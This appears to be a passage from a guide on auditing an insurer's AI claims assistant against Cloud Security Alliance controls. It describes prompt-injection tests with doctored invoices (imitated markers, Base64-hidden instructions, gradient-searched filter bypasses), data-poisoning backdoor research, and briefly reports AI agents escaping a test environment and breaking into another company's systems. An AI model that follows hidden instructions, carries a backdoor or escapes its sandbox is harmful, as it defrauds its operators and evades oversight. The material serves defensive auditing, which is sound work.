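The report may also list controls that the developer expects its customers to operate, such as keeping their API keys secret. Accountants call these complementary user entity controls. An API key is the password that the insurer's software uses to identify itself to the developer. If the insurer's engineers have pasted the key into a shared document, the developer's clean report gives the insurer little protection. The auditor can test these controls directly because the insurer is responsible for them. The Alliance lists API key management among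 the customer responsibilities to test under STA-07.

The auditor can also test the rented model by sending it doctored invoices through the API with the insurer's filter switched off. This gives direct evidence of whether the model follows hidden instructions, however the developer trained it, but doesn't explain why. The developer's terms may forbid attacks on the model, so the insurer should get written permission first.

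Some objectives will remain without evidence, and the auditor should record each one as a gap. The entry should name the objective, the supplier, the evidence the auditor asked for, and any of the insurer's own controls that would limit the damage. For example, if the auditor could learn nothing about how the developer trained the model, the entry could note that the payment limit would still cap the loss from a single fraudulent invoice. Marking the objective "inherited" would be worse than recording a gap, because a reader would assume that someone had checked it.

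### Listing the AI components

Payroll gives the auditor a reliable list of staff who have left, but there is often no equally reliable list for AI components. An engineer can produce a new version of the filter in an afternoon, or change the assistant's behaviour by editing the prompt, the standing instructions that the insurer's software sends to the model with each request.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers, the auditor checks that an inventory is complete by comparing records that different people or programs produce. For AIS-04, the auditor compares the list of models from the registry and experiment-tracking systems with training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. AIS-13, which concerns running tools in isolated environments, calls for a wider inventory that includes tools, plugins, fine-tuning environments and safety systems. The auditor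 checks this inventory against deployment records, technical documentation and the provider's public announcements. If the provider has advertised a feature that is missing from the inventory, the inventory is incomplete.

AIS-14 adds caches, which store earlier results so that the system does not repeat work. They are easy to forget because they exist only for speed. But if the insurer deleted a doctored invoice from its document store and a copy stayed in a cache, the hidden instruction could still reach the model.

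| Component | Where the insurer would list it | What the auditor could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | Contract and configuration files | Model names in the request logs; the developer's bills |
| Filter versions | Model registry | Training log; deployment log |
| Prompts | Code repository | Text of requests in the logs |
| Tools | Design documents | Permissions of the assistant's accounts in the claims and payment systems |
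| Caches | Architecture diagram | Settings on the running servers |

Suppose the insurer's registry lists 12 versions of the filter for the year. The deployment log, where the release software records each new version it puts on the live servers, lists 14. The auditor matches the two lists by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, because engineers sometimes give one file two names. All 12 registered versions appear in the log, along with two that are not in the registry.

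The auditor needs to match individual versions because comparing totals gives only the minimum number missing from the registry. With 14 live versions and 12 registered, at least two are missing, but if one of the registered versions had never gone live, three would be missing. Even if both lists had 14 entries, they could contain different files.

The training log helps explain the two extra versions. One was an emergency fix, which an engineer trained and released on a Saturday after claimants found a way around the filter. It ran for nine days. The other was an experiment that screened 5% of incoming documents for one afternoon. Neither went through the attack tests that the insurer requires before a release.

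If the auditor had relied on the registry, all 12 versions would have passed, giving a deviation rate of zero instead of the true rate of 14% (2 in 14). Versions missing from a registry have probably skipped other steps too, so an incomplete list biases the result in the insurer's favour. With only 14 versions, the auditor should check them all.

The rate also weights both versions equally, although they screened very different numbers of documents. If the assistant receives 1,000 documents a day, the emergency version screened about 9,000 and the experiment about 25.

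The auditor reports the two untested releases and the incomplete registry separately. Any other test that took its population from the registry needs repeating. The auditor should also ask whether an engineer can put a file on the live servers without using the release software, since the deployment log would then be incomplete too. A partial check is to compare the hash of the running filter with the latest entry in the log.

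The same method doesn't work for the rented model. The insurer's logs record the name of the model it requested, but the developer could change what runs under that name, and the insurer might never know.

### What each level of access lets an auditor test

Much of the debate about access uses terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, including its parameters (weights) and intermediate calculations, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

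An auditor of the claims assistant would combine these in roughly three levels.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the whole assistant pays out on a doctored invoice | Which control stopped an attack; how anyone built or approved the system |
| Queries, internal logs and documents | Approval of filter releases; access reviews; response to alerts; whether the insurer ran the tests it reports | Poisoned training examples; weaknesses that only a search using the weights would find |
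| All of these, plus weights and training data | Data poisoning checks; integrity of model files; resistance to the strongest attacks on the filter | Weaknesses that no known method finds |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share and has to guess which ones matter. Queries are unreliable for finding jailbreaks or hidden triggers planted through data poisoning. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

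With black-box access, the auditor also can't see the separate parts of a system, including its input and output filters. Suppose the assistant refuses to pay on 50 doctored invoices. The filter may have blocked all 50, or it may have let them all through and the model didn't follow the instructions in them. Either way, the other control could be useless, and the auditor wouldn't know until the insurer changed the one that worked.

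White-box access also makes attacks stronger. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would move the model towards a chosen output, and use them to search for text that gets past the filter. The results often look like gibberish, so a person writing attacks by hand would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues add that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, were found by running this kind of search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones.

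This matters for the insurer because it built its filter from an open-weight model. An attacker who guesses which one can download it, search for attacks at leisure, and try them on the claims assistant. An auditor limited to queries would have less information than a capable attacker, so white-box testing is a realistic test of the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces evidence about how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage holds only if the auditor tests the system that customers use. The two papers are compatible, since an auditor can require query access and still need deeper access.

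How much more depends on the question, according to an experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied the probes' size, their access to the model and the number of queries. They scored two of the tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

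The first of these two tasks was to detect whether a developer had answered a query honestly or had substituted the model's answer to a different input. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's internals raised the score. The second task was to detect lies by language models. A probe given only text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 exchanges. A probe also given a single layer of the model's internal calculations scored 0.92 after training on only 100. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing to the score.

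The third task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped more than access did, which makes sense because this difference is an average over the model's outputs.

None of these tasks is a security test, so the figures do not apply to the claims assistant, though the pattern may. Estimating how often a fixed set of doctored invoices gets through is also a question about outputs, so the auditor might do better to ask for more queries instead of the weights. The case for white-box access is much stronger when the auditor needs to find the worst invoice an attacker could write. Goyal and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about tools that read a model's internals. Probes with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

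### Why companies limit access

A developer's weights and training methods are valuable, and a leak could help both competitors and attackers. Even queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used API access to extract training data and to train imitations of leading models. The law can also restrict what a company shares. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention privacy law and export controls, which may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They also worry that an auditor who works for several developers could carry information between them.

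These concerns are reasonable, but they are mostly arguments for controlling how auditors work. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor could run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface would need careful design, because someone could use some intermediate results to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

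Software that protects each side's information during an evaluation is still immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such software, but only on small systems that were not in production.

A recent investigation shows how much a company's terms can limit what outsiders learn. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues describe theirs as the only external investigation. The parties agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not test for themselves how it behaved.

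### Tying access to levels of assurance

Auditors can state how much confidence each amount of access can support. In work led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit could miss |
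|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
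| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, while at AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers receive. Even at AAL-1 the auditor can switch off the safety filters and test the model and the filters separately, which addresses one of the main objections to black-box audits.

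Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for such audits.

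A single ladder of access levels is also a simplification. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that deeper access helps a lot with some questions and hardly at all with others, so an access level is most informative when the report also lists the questions the auditor used that access to answer.

The insurer is not a frontier developer, and a $300,000 audit would be hard to justify for an assistant that makes small payments. The levels would still be useful to the insurer if the developer of the model it rents had undergone such an audit. An AAL-1 report would be some evidence about the model's behaviour, but would not establish that the developer follows its written procedures for protecting training data.

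For its own audit, the insurer can give the auditor full access to the filter at little commercial risk. The training examples include claimants' letters, so the auditor should work on a copy that stays on the insurer's premises. The auditor should keep the attack texts from the filter's engineers until the test is over, so that nobody can train the filter to recognise them. For the rented model, the agreement should let the auditor send queries with the filter on and off, and set a high enough limit on the number of queries.

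The agreement should also specify what happens if someone refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, in line with existing auditing standards. That would be fair if the insurer withheld its deployment log. It would be harsher on the developer of the rented model, which may never have agreed to let its customers audit it, so in that case the auditor should record a gap instead.

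## Turning a control objective into evidence

Once the scope and access are settled, the auditor decides what evidence to collect for each objective. An objective rarely specifies a document to read or a test to run, so the auditor uses the audit steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines.

The approach comes from cloud audits. Auditors could previously use a workbook to write their own test for each control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCMv4.0 Auditing Guidelines* (2021) supplied ready-made steps for every control in the CCM. An auditor of the claims assistant still needs a test plan, because the AICM steps do not specify which doctored invoices to send or how many.

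### How a guideline is built

Each guideline begins with the control specification, the AICM's name for the control objective, which is the same for every role. The audit steps follow. In the fullest guidelines they form four stages:

1. The auditor questions the control owners, the people responsible for running the control, and obtains their policies and designs.
2. The auditor obtains a list of everything the control should cover, checks that it is complete, and sorts it by risk.
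3. The auditor inspects evidence for a sample from that list.
4. The auditor evaluates whether the control achieves its objective and how the organisation keeps it up to date.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers include all four stages for the objectives on isolating tools (AIS-13), protecting caches (AIS-14) and separating instructions from data (AIS-15). Other guidelines are plain lists of steps. MDS-06, on analysing possible attacks, has nine steps, but none of them is to obtain a list of models. Its specification requires an analysis for each model, so the auditor has to add that stage or risk missing a model that nobody analysed.

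Before following the steps, it helps to break the specification into separate questions, as NIST does with its determination statements. Each question may need different evidence, and a single "met" or "not met" for the whole specification can hide that the auditor answered only the easiest question.

### AIS-15 and the doctored invoice

AIS-15, Prompt Differentiation, requires mechanisms that let a model distinguish a user's instructions from data and from system instructions. In the claims assistant, a user's instruction might be a claimant's message asking the insurer to pay for a broken windscreen. The data include the repair invoice and the policy terms. The system instructions are the insurer's standing prompt, which sets out when the assistant may pay.

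The objective is difficult because a language model receives all of this as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the developer trains the model to follow the system instructions and treat documents as information, but unusual wording can overcome this learned tendency. Databases solve a similar problem more reliably. A program can send the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command.

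An auditor applying AIS-15 to the claims assistant checks whether the insurer has built a way to separate instructions from data, whether all text from outsiders passes through it, and whether the model ignores instructions in the data. The specification strictly requires only the mechanism, but the audit steps also cover whether it works, which determines whether the insurer loses money.

The auditor starts with the Cloud Security Alliance's 16 steps for application providers, which begin with interviews of product managers, interface designers and engineers. Specific questions are the most useful. Where in the request does the text of an invoice go? Who can change the standing prompt? What happens if an invoice contains the marker the insurer uses to show where a document ends? An attacker who can imitate that marker may be able to make the rest of the invoice look like an instruction from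 the insurer.

The auditor next lists the features that use the model. Suppose the insurer names three: answering claimants' questions, reading invoices, and summarising letters for staff. The Alliance asks the auditor to compare this list with the product documentation, the code and the services that build prompts. A search of the insurer's code for calls to the rented model finds a fourth feature, a nightly job that sorts incoming email.

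The Alliance describes the complete list as covering every component that puts "user inputs" into a prompt. Read literally, this could leave out an invoice that a garage sends straight to the insurer, because the garage isn't a user of the assistant. The auditor should therefore also list every route by which an outsider's text can reach the model. For the claims assistant, these are claimants' messages, uploaded documents, letters and emails, and the accident description in each claim record. The last route is easy to miss because the claimant's text arrives from the insurer's own claims system, through the tool for reading claims.

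The auditor ranks the routes by risk, using factors such as how freely outsiders can write and which other systems the feature can reach. Routes that can lead to a payment come first, so the auditor would spend much more time on invoices than on the letter summaries.

The auditor first inspects the code that builds each request, and checks that the insurer stores the standing prompt separately, tracks changes to it, and adds outside text only when it creates the request. The insurer's server should assemble the request, because a claimant could alter anything assembled in a web browser. The code should also remove or neutralise imitation markers.

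To see whether the running system matches the code, the auditor can draw 25 logged requests from each route and check where the outside text ended up. The same program builds every request on a route, so a small sample is informative. If the insurer changed the program in May, the auditor needs separate samples from before and after the change.

Suppose this inspection finds that invoices go in the part of the request reserved for data, while accident descriptions go in the same part as the insurer's instructions. This is a design fault, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether an attacker could exploit it.

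The Alliance then has the auditor try to get past the separation. Its suggestions include imitating the markers, putting instructions in data fields, changing the text's encoding, and submitting oddly formatted content. The auditor works on a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy payment account, and sends each kind of attack through each route. It is also useful to write the hidden instruction in Base64, a way of representing data as letters and digits, because the model may be able to read it even if the filter cannot.

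For each attempt, the auditor should check the record of payments as well as the assistant's reply, because the assistant could pay a claim and then tell the claimant that it needs further review. The auditor should also send ordinary invoices, because an assistant that refused every invoice would resist all the attacks but be useless. The Alliance has auditors consider whether security leaves the application usable.

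In our example, none of the doctored invoices produces a payment, but several of the doctored accident descriptions do. The auditor now has a strong finding, because the test shows that the weakness matters and the code shows where to fix it. If the auditor had only reviewed the code, the insurer's engineers could have replied that the model would ignore such instructions.

For the rest of the inspection, the auditor examines the insurer's guidance for its engineers and the insurer's use of the developer's message format. The Alliance gives product-specific examples of these formats, but formats change, so the auditor should rely on the developer's current documentation.

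Under AIS-15, the Alliance has a model provider's auditor examine how the developer formatted its training data and whether it penalised the model for following the wrong instructions. The insurer's auditor cannot do this for the rented model, but the Alliance also expects a developer to disclose the known limits of its model's instruction separation, along with test results. The auditor can ask for these disclosures and record a gap if the developer has none.

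### Ranking the evidence

The PCAOB's ranking of audit tests, from inquiry up to re-performance, was designed for financial controls and doesn't include attacking the system as a test. The ranking below adds that test and orders, from weakest to strongest, the evidence that instructions hidden in documents don't control the claims assistant.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
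|---|---|---|
| Policy | The insurer intends to separate instructions from documents | Whether anyone has done so |
| Interview | The engineers can explain how the separation works | Whether their account is accurate |
| Configuration | The current code and settings put documents in the right place | Earlier months; whether the model ignores instructions there |
| Log | Real requests had the right form during the year | Whether the model would resist an attack |
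| Insurer's own test report | The insurer reports attacking the assistant with certain results | Whether the attacks were any good and the report is complete |
| Re-performance | The auditor can repeat the insurer's results | Whether attacks outside the insurer's set would work |
| Auditor's own attack test | How the assistant responds to attacks the insurer did not choose | Stronger attacks; behaviour at other times |

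The policy comes last here because it records only what the insurer wants to happen, while an engineer can at least describe what does happen. This order departs from the PCAOB's, which ranks inspection of documents above inquiry.

Test reports vary widely in quality. For companies buying AI services, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that reports of attack tests cover the relevant attacks, use recognised methods and document the fixes. It also tells buyers to require certifications, audits or third-party assessments from suppliers "rather than self-attestation". The insurer's auditor should be just as sceptical of the insurer's own report. At a minimum, the report should identify the version of the filter, the attacks, the number of attempts and who carried them out. It should also include the original inputs and outputs, because the auditor cannot verify a summary such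 as "the filter blocked 98% of attacks" without them.

When re-performing a test of the filter, the auditor can compare results item by item, because the filter's parameters are fixed and the same version should produce practically the same output for the same text. The rented model may produce different outputs for the same request, so the auditor can compare only the rates. If the insurer reported 3 successful attacks in 200 and the auditor found 5 when repeating the test, chance could easily explain the difference. If the auditor found 40, something has changed or the report was wrong.

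An attack test, like a penetration test, can prove that a control can fail but not that it will hold. A single payment on a doctored invoice is enough to prove that the control can fail, but a system that refuses every doctored invoice in the test could still pay a later one.

The ranking of evidence would change for a different claim. If the question is whether the filter ran all year, a complete log is better evidence than any attack the auditor carries out in September. To draw a conclusion about February from a September test, the auditor also needs the log. Deployment records might show that the filter and the standing prompt were the same in both months, but not whether the rented model was.

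### The best evidence for eight controls

The control determines how far up this ranking an auditor can get. The evidence requests below are adapted from the Alliance's guidelines to fit the claims assistant. The last two columns are judgements about this example.

| Control and objective | Evidence requested | Strongest evidence obtainable | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-09 Input Validation: block or alter hostile input | Filter design, performance figures, reports of attack tests | The auditor's attacks on the filter, using its weights | Resistance to attacks the auditor did not find |
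| AIS-11 Agents Security Boundaries: limit what an agent can do | List of permitted actions, technical limits, logs of violations | A direct call to the payment tool for more than the limit | Whether the assistant will make wrongful payments below the limit |
| AIS-14 AI Cache Protection: protect stored results | List of caches, access settings, rules for clearing them | A search of every listed cache for a test document the auditor has deleted | Whether there are caches that nobody listed |
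| AIS-15 Prompt Differentiation: separate instructions from data | Request templates, code, sample requests | Doctored text sent through every known route | How the developer trained the model; how a later version would behave |
| MDS-06 Adversarial Attack Analysis: assess the threats to each model | Threat analysis, ranking of attacks, record of updates | Comparison with an analysis the auditor makes independently | Whether both analyses missed the same attack |
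| MDS-07 Robustness against Adversarial Attack: harden the model | Description of hardening, test results, record of any loss in performance | The auditor's attacks on the filter before and after hardening | Whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable |
| MDS-08 Model Integrity Checks: detect unauthorised changes to model files | Stored hashes, records of comparisons | A hash that the auditor calculates from the running file | Whether the approved file was safe in the first place |
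| MDS-12 Open Model Risk Assessment: manage the risks of open models | Risk assessment, protections, security tests | Attacks that the auditor develops on the public model and tries on the filter | What attackers have already found in the public model |

Two of these tests have a definite right answer. The payment tool should refuse a payment above its limit, and the hash of the running file should match the approved one. Ordinary software enforces the payment limit, so a hidden instruction cannot override it. The auditor can therefore be far more confident that the limit will cap the loss from a fraudulent invoice at, say, £500 than that the assistant will reject the invoice. An insurer that wants firm assurance should rely on controls like the payment limit for as much of its protection as possible.

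### Guidelines that ask for records and guidelines that ask for attacks

Auditing the Model Security domain mostly involves examining records. The guidelines for model providers have 83 numbered steps for the domain's 13 objectives, ranging from four each for MDS-01 and MDS-04 to nine each for MDS-02 and MDS-06. The count excludes two unnumbered instructions in MDS-01. A step counts as an attack here only if the auditor, rather than the provider, is supposed to try to defeat a control.

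| Kind of step | Number |
|---|---|
| The auditor attacks the system | 0 |
| The auditor examines the provider's own attack testing | 3 |
| The auditor examines policies, documents, settings or other measures | 80 |

The three steps on the provider's attack testing are in MDS-06, MDS-07 and MDS-12. The total of zero depends partly on how one interprets the word "verify". Ignoring any headings, 21 of the steps begin with that word. An auditor could verify that the insurer had hardened its filter by reading a training log or by attacking the filter. Either would satisfy the wording, but reading the log takes much less work.

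The steps for application providers are similar. The closest they come to an attack in this domain is MDS-01, where the auditor of a company that uses someone else's model should "assess the application for vulnerabilities". That could mean anything from a code review to a full penetration test.

In AIS-15, by contrast, the auditor has to "perform targeted testing", though this is only one of the 16 steps. The difference is hard to justify by subject, because prompt injection also comes up in AIS-13, on isolating tools, where the model provider's auditor reviews evidence of tests the provider has already carried out. For AIS-09, on input validation, the auditor checks that the provider regularly conducts red teaming, in which people act as attackers. An auditor who followed these guidelines exactly would try the doctored invoice for AIS-15 but rely on other people's tests of it for the other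 controls. It makes more sense to plan one set of attacks that can serve as evidence for all of them.

Cloud auditors already test some controls directly. The Cloud Security Alliance has them test whether a provider's APIs limit the rate of requests and require users to authenticate. But an auditor can check a rate limit in minutes by sending requests faster than it allows, whereas an attack on the input filter has no natural end because there is always another wording to try.

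Records are adequate evidence for many of the other objectives. For example, an approval record shows whether someone approved a model's documentation, so no attack is needed. The shortage of attack steps matters mainly for MDS-07 and the parts of MDS-06 and MDS-12 that concern how the model behaves. For those, the provider has usually chosen the attacks, carried them out and written the report.

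### The missing pass marks

MDS-07 concerns hardening, which means changing a model so that attacks succeed less often, for example by training the insurer's filter on more attacks. Only one of the six steps in its guideline for model providers directly addresses whether hardening works. In that step, the auditor assesses the provider's test results and confirms that its techniques "effectively mitigate identified vulnerabilities".

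The guideline doesn't specify an attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the system do what its controls should prevent), a sample size, or an attack budget (the attempts, time, skill and access that the attackers have). The auditor must also check that hardening doesn't "unduly" reduce the model's performance, but the guideline doesn't quantify that limit either.

The provider also partly determines the scope of the test, because MDS-07 covers the attacks that the provider identified in its threat analysis under MDS-06. If the insurer's analysis considered abusive messages from claimants but overlooked doctored invoices, the insurer could satisfy the wording of MDS-07 by hardening its filter against abusive messages alone. The auditor should therefore finish assessing the threat analysis before relying on any test of hardening.

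There are good reasons not to set a universal number. Attacks change quickly, and a rate measured against last year's attacks may be a poor guide to this year's. A failure rate that an insurer could tolerate for £200 payments would be alarming in a system that controls a power station. A fixed test would also encourage providers to train their models to pass it. In its introductions to the guidelines for model, application and cloud providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures as the technology changes. When the Alliance put a draft out for public comment, its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) described the steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive by nature".

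The cost is that two competent auditors can reach different results on the same system. Imagine that each has the same 40 doctored invoices. One auditor sends each invoice once, and the assistant pays on one of them, a success rate of 2.5%. The other sends each invoice ten times, as a patient attacker might, and counts it as a success if the assistant pays at least once. If every attempt has an independent 2.5% chance of success, the expected rate is

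1 − (1 − 0.025)^10 ≈ 0.22,

or about nine of the 40 invoices. The first auditor might reasonably conclude that hardening is effective and the second that it isn't, though both have followed the guideline. This sits awkwardly with the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025), which promotes the guidelines as "ensuring consistent evaluation".

Financial auditors also use judgement to set tolerable deviation rates, but their rates fall within a familiar range, a convention that auditors of AI systems lack.

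The Alliance could have required more without setting a universal number. For MDS-10, which covers monitoring a model's performance, the auditor assesses whether the provider has set acceptable thresholds for each measure. The same approach would work for MDS-07. Every provider would set its limit in advance, as the insurer should, and state the attack budget it applies to. A provider could still choose a weak limit, but customers would be able to see it.

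### One objective in the cloud and AI guidelines

The cloud guidelines partly solve this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) includes audit steps for the cloud controls, and the AICM guidelines for cloud providers repeat many of them alongside the newer AI steps. AIS-05, Application Security Testing, is a good control for comparing the two sets of steps.

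| Guideline for AIS-05 | Steps | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| CCM version 4.1 | 3 | Testing strategy; acceptance criteria for new systems; automated releases |
| AICM, cloud provider | 4 | The same subjects, with AI-specific provisions for releases and continuous improvement |
| AICM, model provider | 5 | Tests of training pipelines and interfaces; record of changes; attack testing; current good practice |
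| AICM, application provider | 6 | Tests for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse; tracking and fixing of problems; periodic review |

The AI versions are much more specific about threats. An auditor using only the three cloud steps could approve the insurer's testing strategy without asking whether anyone had tried a prompt injection. That omission would be hard to miss when following the steps for application providers.

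But the steps for model and application providers also omit a step from the cloud version, in which the auditor determines the acceptance criteria for a new system (the results it must achieve before release). The AIS-05 specification still requires these criteria for new systems, upgrades and versions. An auditor following either AI version would check that attack tests happen, but not what result would stop a release.

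The insurer's auditor can also use the cloud step. Under AIS-05, the auditor would ask what attack success rate prevents the insurer from releasing a new version of the filter, who set that rate, and whether the insurer has ever held back a version for exceeding it. If the insurer has no such criterion, it does not meet the AIS-05 specification, and the auditor can report that without deciding what the rate should be.

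### Faults in the guideline text

Some of the guidelines contain drafting errors that affect an audit. The clearest error is in MDS-13, on safe file formats for models. According to its text, the version for model providers focuses on the responsibilities of the orchestrated service provider (OSP). Its six numbered items are comments, such as "Conversion security review addresses the critical risk point of format transformations", rather than steps an auditor can carry out. They match, one by one, the six actual steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for OSPs. Someone appears to have pasted an explanation of the OSP steps into the guideline for model providers.

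| Guideline | Fault | What the auditor can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-13, model provider | Comments on an orchestrated service provider's duties | The version for application providers, which names file formats that can run harmful code |
| MDS-03 (model documentation), application provider | Repeats the six steps on digital signatures from MDS-09 word for word | The version for model providers or AI customers |
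| SEF-02 (managing incidents), model provider | First step checks the application provider's policies | The same step, applied to the model provider |
| MDS-07, AI customer | Repeats the application provider's steps, including "the AP's implementation" | The application provider's evidence, plus a check of how the customer has set up the service |

The first two faults affect the insurer because it holds both roles. The error in MDS-03 is more dangerous because the steps make sense by themselves. An auditor could check the digital signatures, which show who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it. The auditor could then mark the objective on model documentation as met without reading the documentation to see whether it described the filter's known weaknesses. The same signature checks would count again under MDS-09.

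The wording can also confuse the auditor's role with the provider's. Several steps call for the auditor to "ensure" that the provider does something, such as running attack tests. An auditor who arranged those tests for the insurer and then assessed the insurer's testing would be judging their own work. It is safer to read "ensure" as "check whether".

The Alliance asked reviewers of the 2025 draft to look for consistency across the roles, but version 1.1 has these faults. They matter less to an auditor who starts from the control specification, because steps unrelated to it are then easy to spot. An auditor who replaces such a step should record the original, the replacement and the reason in the working papers, so that the insurer and next year's auditor know which test supports the conclusion.

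## Testing controls on training data, model files and suppliers

The auditor tests the pipeline-level controls first because they determine which filter is running. If the filter on the live servers is not the one the insurer approved, attack tests on the approved version prove nothing about the live one. Many of the pipeline-level tests resemble those in a cloud audit because they have an exact answer, such as whether two hashes match. Tests of training data are the main exception.

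### Training data

Suppose the insurer fine-tuned its filter on 20,000 messages and documents, each labelled "attack" or "harmless". DSP-20 in the AICM requires the insurer to document where this data came from. DSP-23 requires it to keep versions of the dataset and prevent unauthorised changes.

Ordinary audit methods work well for checking where training data came from and who can edit it. The auditor can draw 60 training examples and trace each to its source, such as a claimant's letter or a purchased collection of attacks. The auditor can also log in to an account that should not have edit permission and try to change an example.

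DSP-21, on preventing and detecting data poisoning, is harder to test. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a model provider's auditor ten steps for verifying that measures such as source checks, access limits and staff training exist. None of the steps tests how much poisoned data these measures would catch. The auditor can estimate this by adding 50 mislabelled examples to a copy of the incoming data and counting how many the insurer's quality checks remove. If they remove 46, the checks miss 8% of crude poisoning and probably more of subtler poisoning.

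### How few poisoned documents are enough

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one. Since large models train on vast amounts of text, even 0.1% would be more than an attacker could practically control.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. The backdoor worked if the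 model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. They also trained the smaller models on half and double the usual data, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models.

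The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in poisoned examples that taught the models to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this held even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

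Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German. They also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training set. The study is therefore not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model, but it undermines the idea that a large training set dilutes a few bad documents until they are harmless.

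### The chance of finding a poisoned document

Suppose an auditor could sample the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the 260 billion tokens would amount to roughly 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^n.

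| Documents in sample | Chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 1,850,000 | 95% |

One person reading 1.85 million documents at a minute each would need about 17 working years. A clean sample of 60 is reasonable evidence when testing controls on departing staff, but here it would be compatible with about 7.5 million poisoned documents. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a plausible paragraph.

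The auditor has a better chance of finding poisoned examples in the filter's training set because it is small. If 50 of its 20,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 60 would include at least one 14% of the time, and a sample of about 1,200 would do so 95% of the time. If only ten were poisoned, the auditor would need to sample more than 5,000 to have the same 95% chance. Nobody knows how many poisoned examples it would take to plant a backdoor in this filter, so the auditor cannot choose a sample size that would settle whether it has one.

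A set of 20,000 examples is small enough for software to check in full. The auditor could have a separate model relabel every example, then read those where the two labels differ. A search for unusual phrases that appear only in examples marked "harmless" would also help, though most of the results would be innocent.

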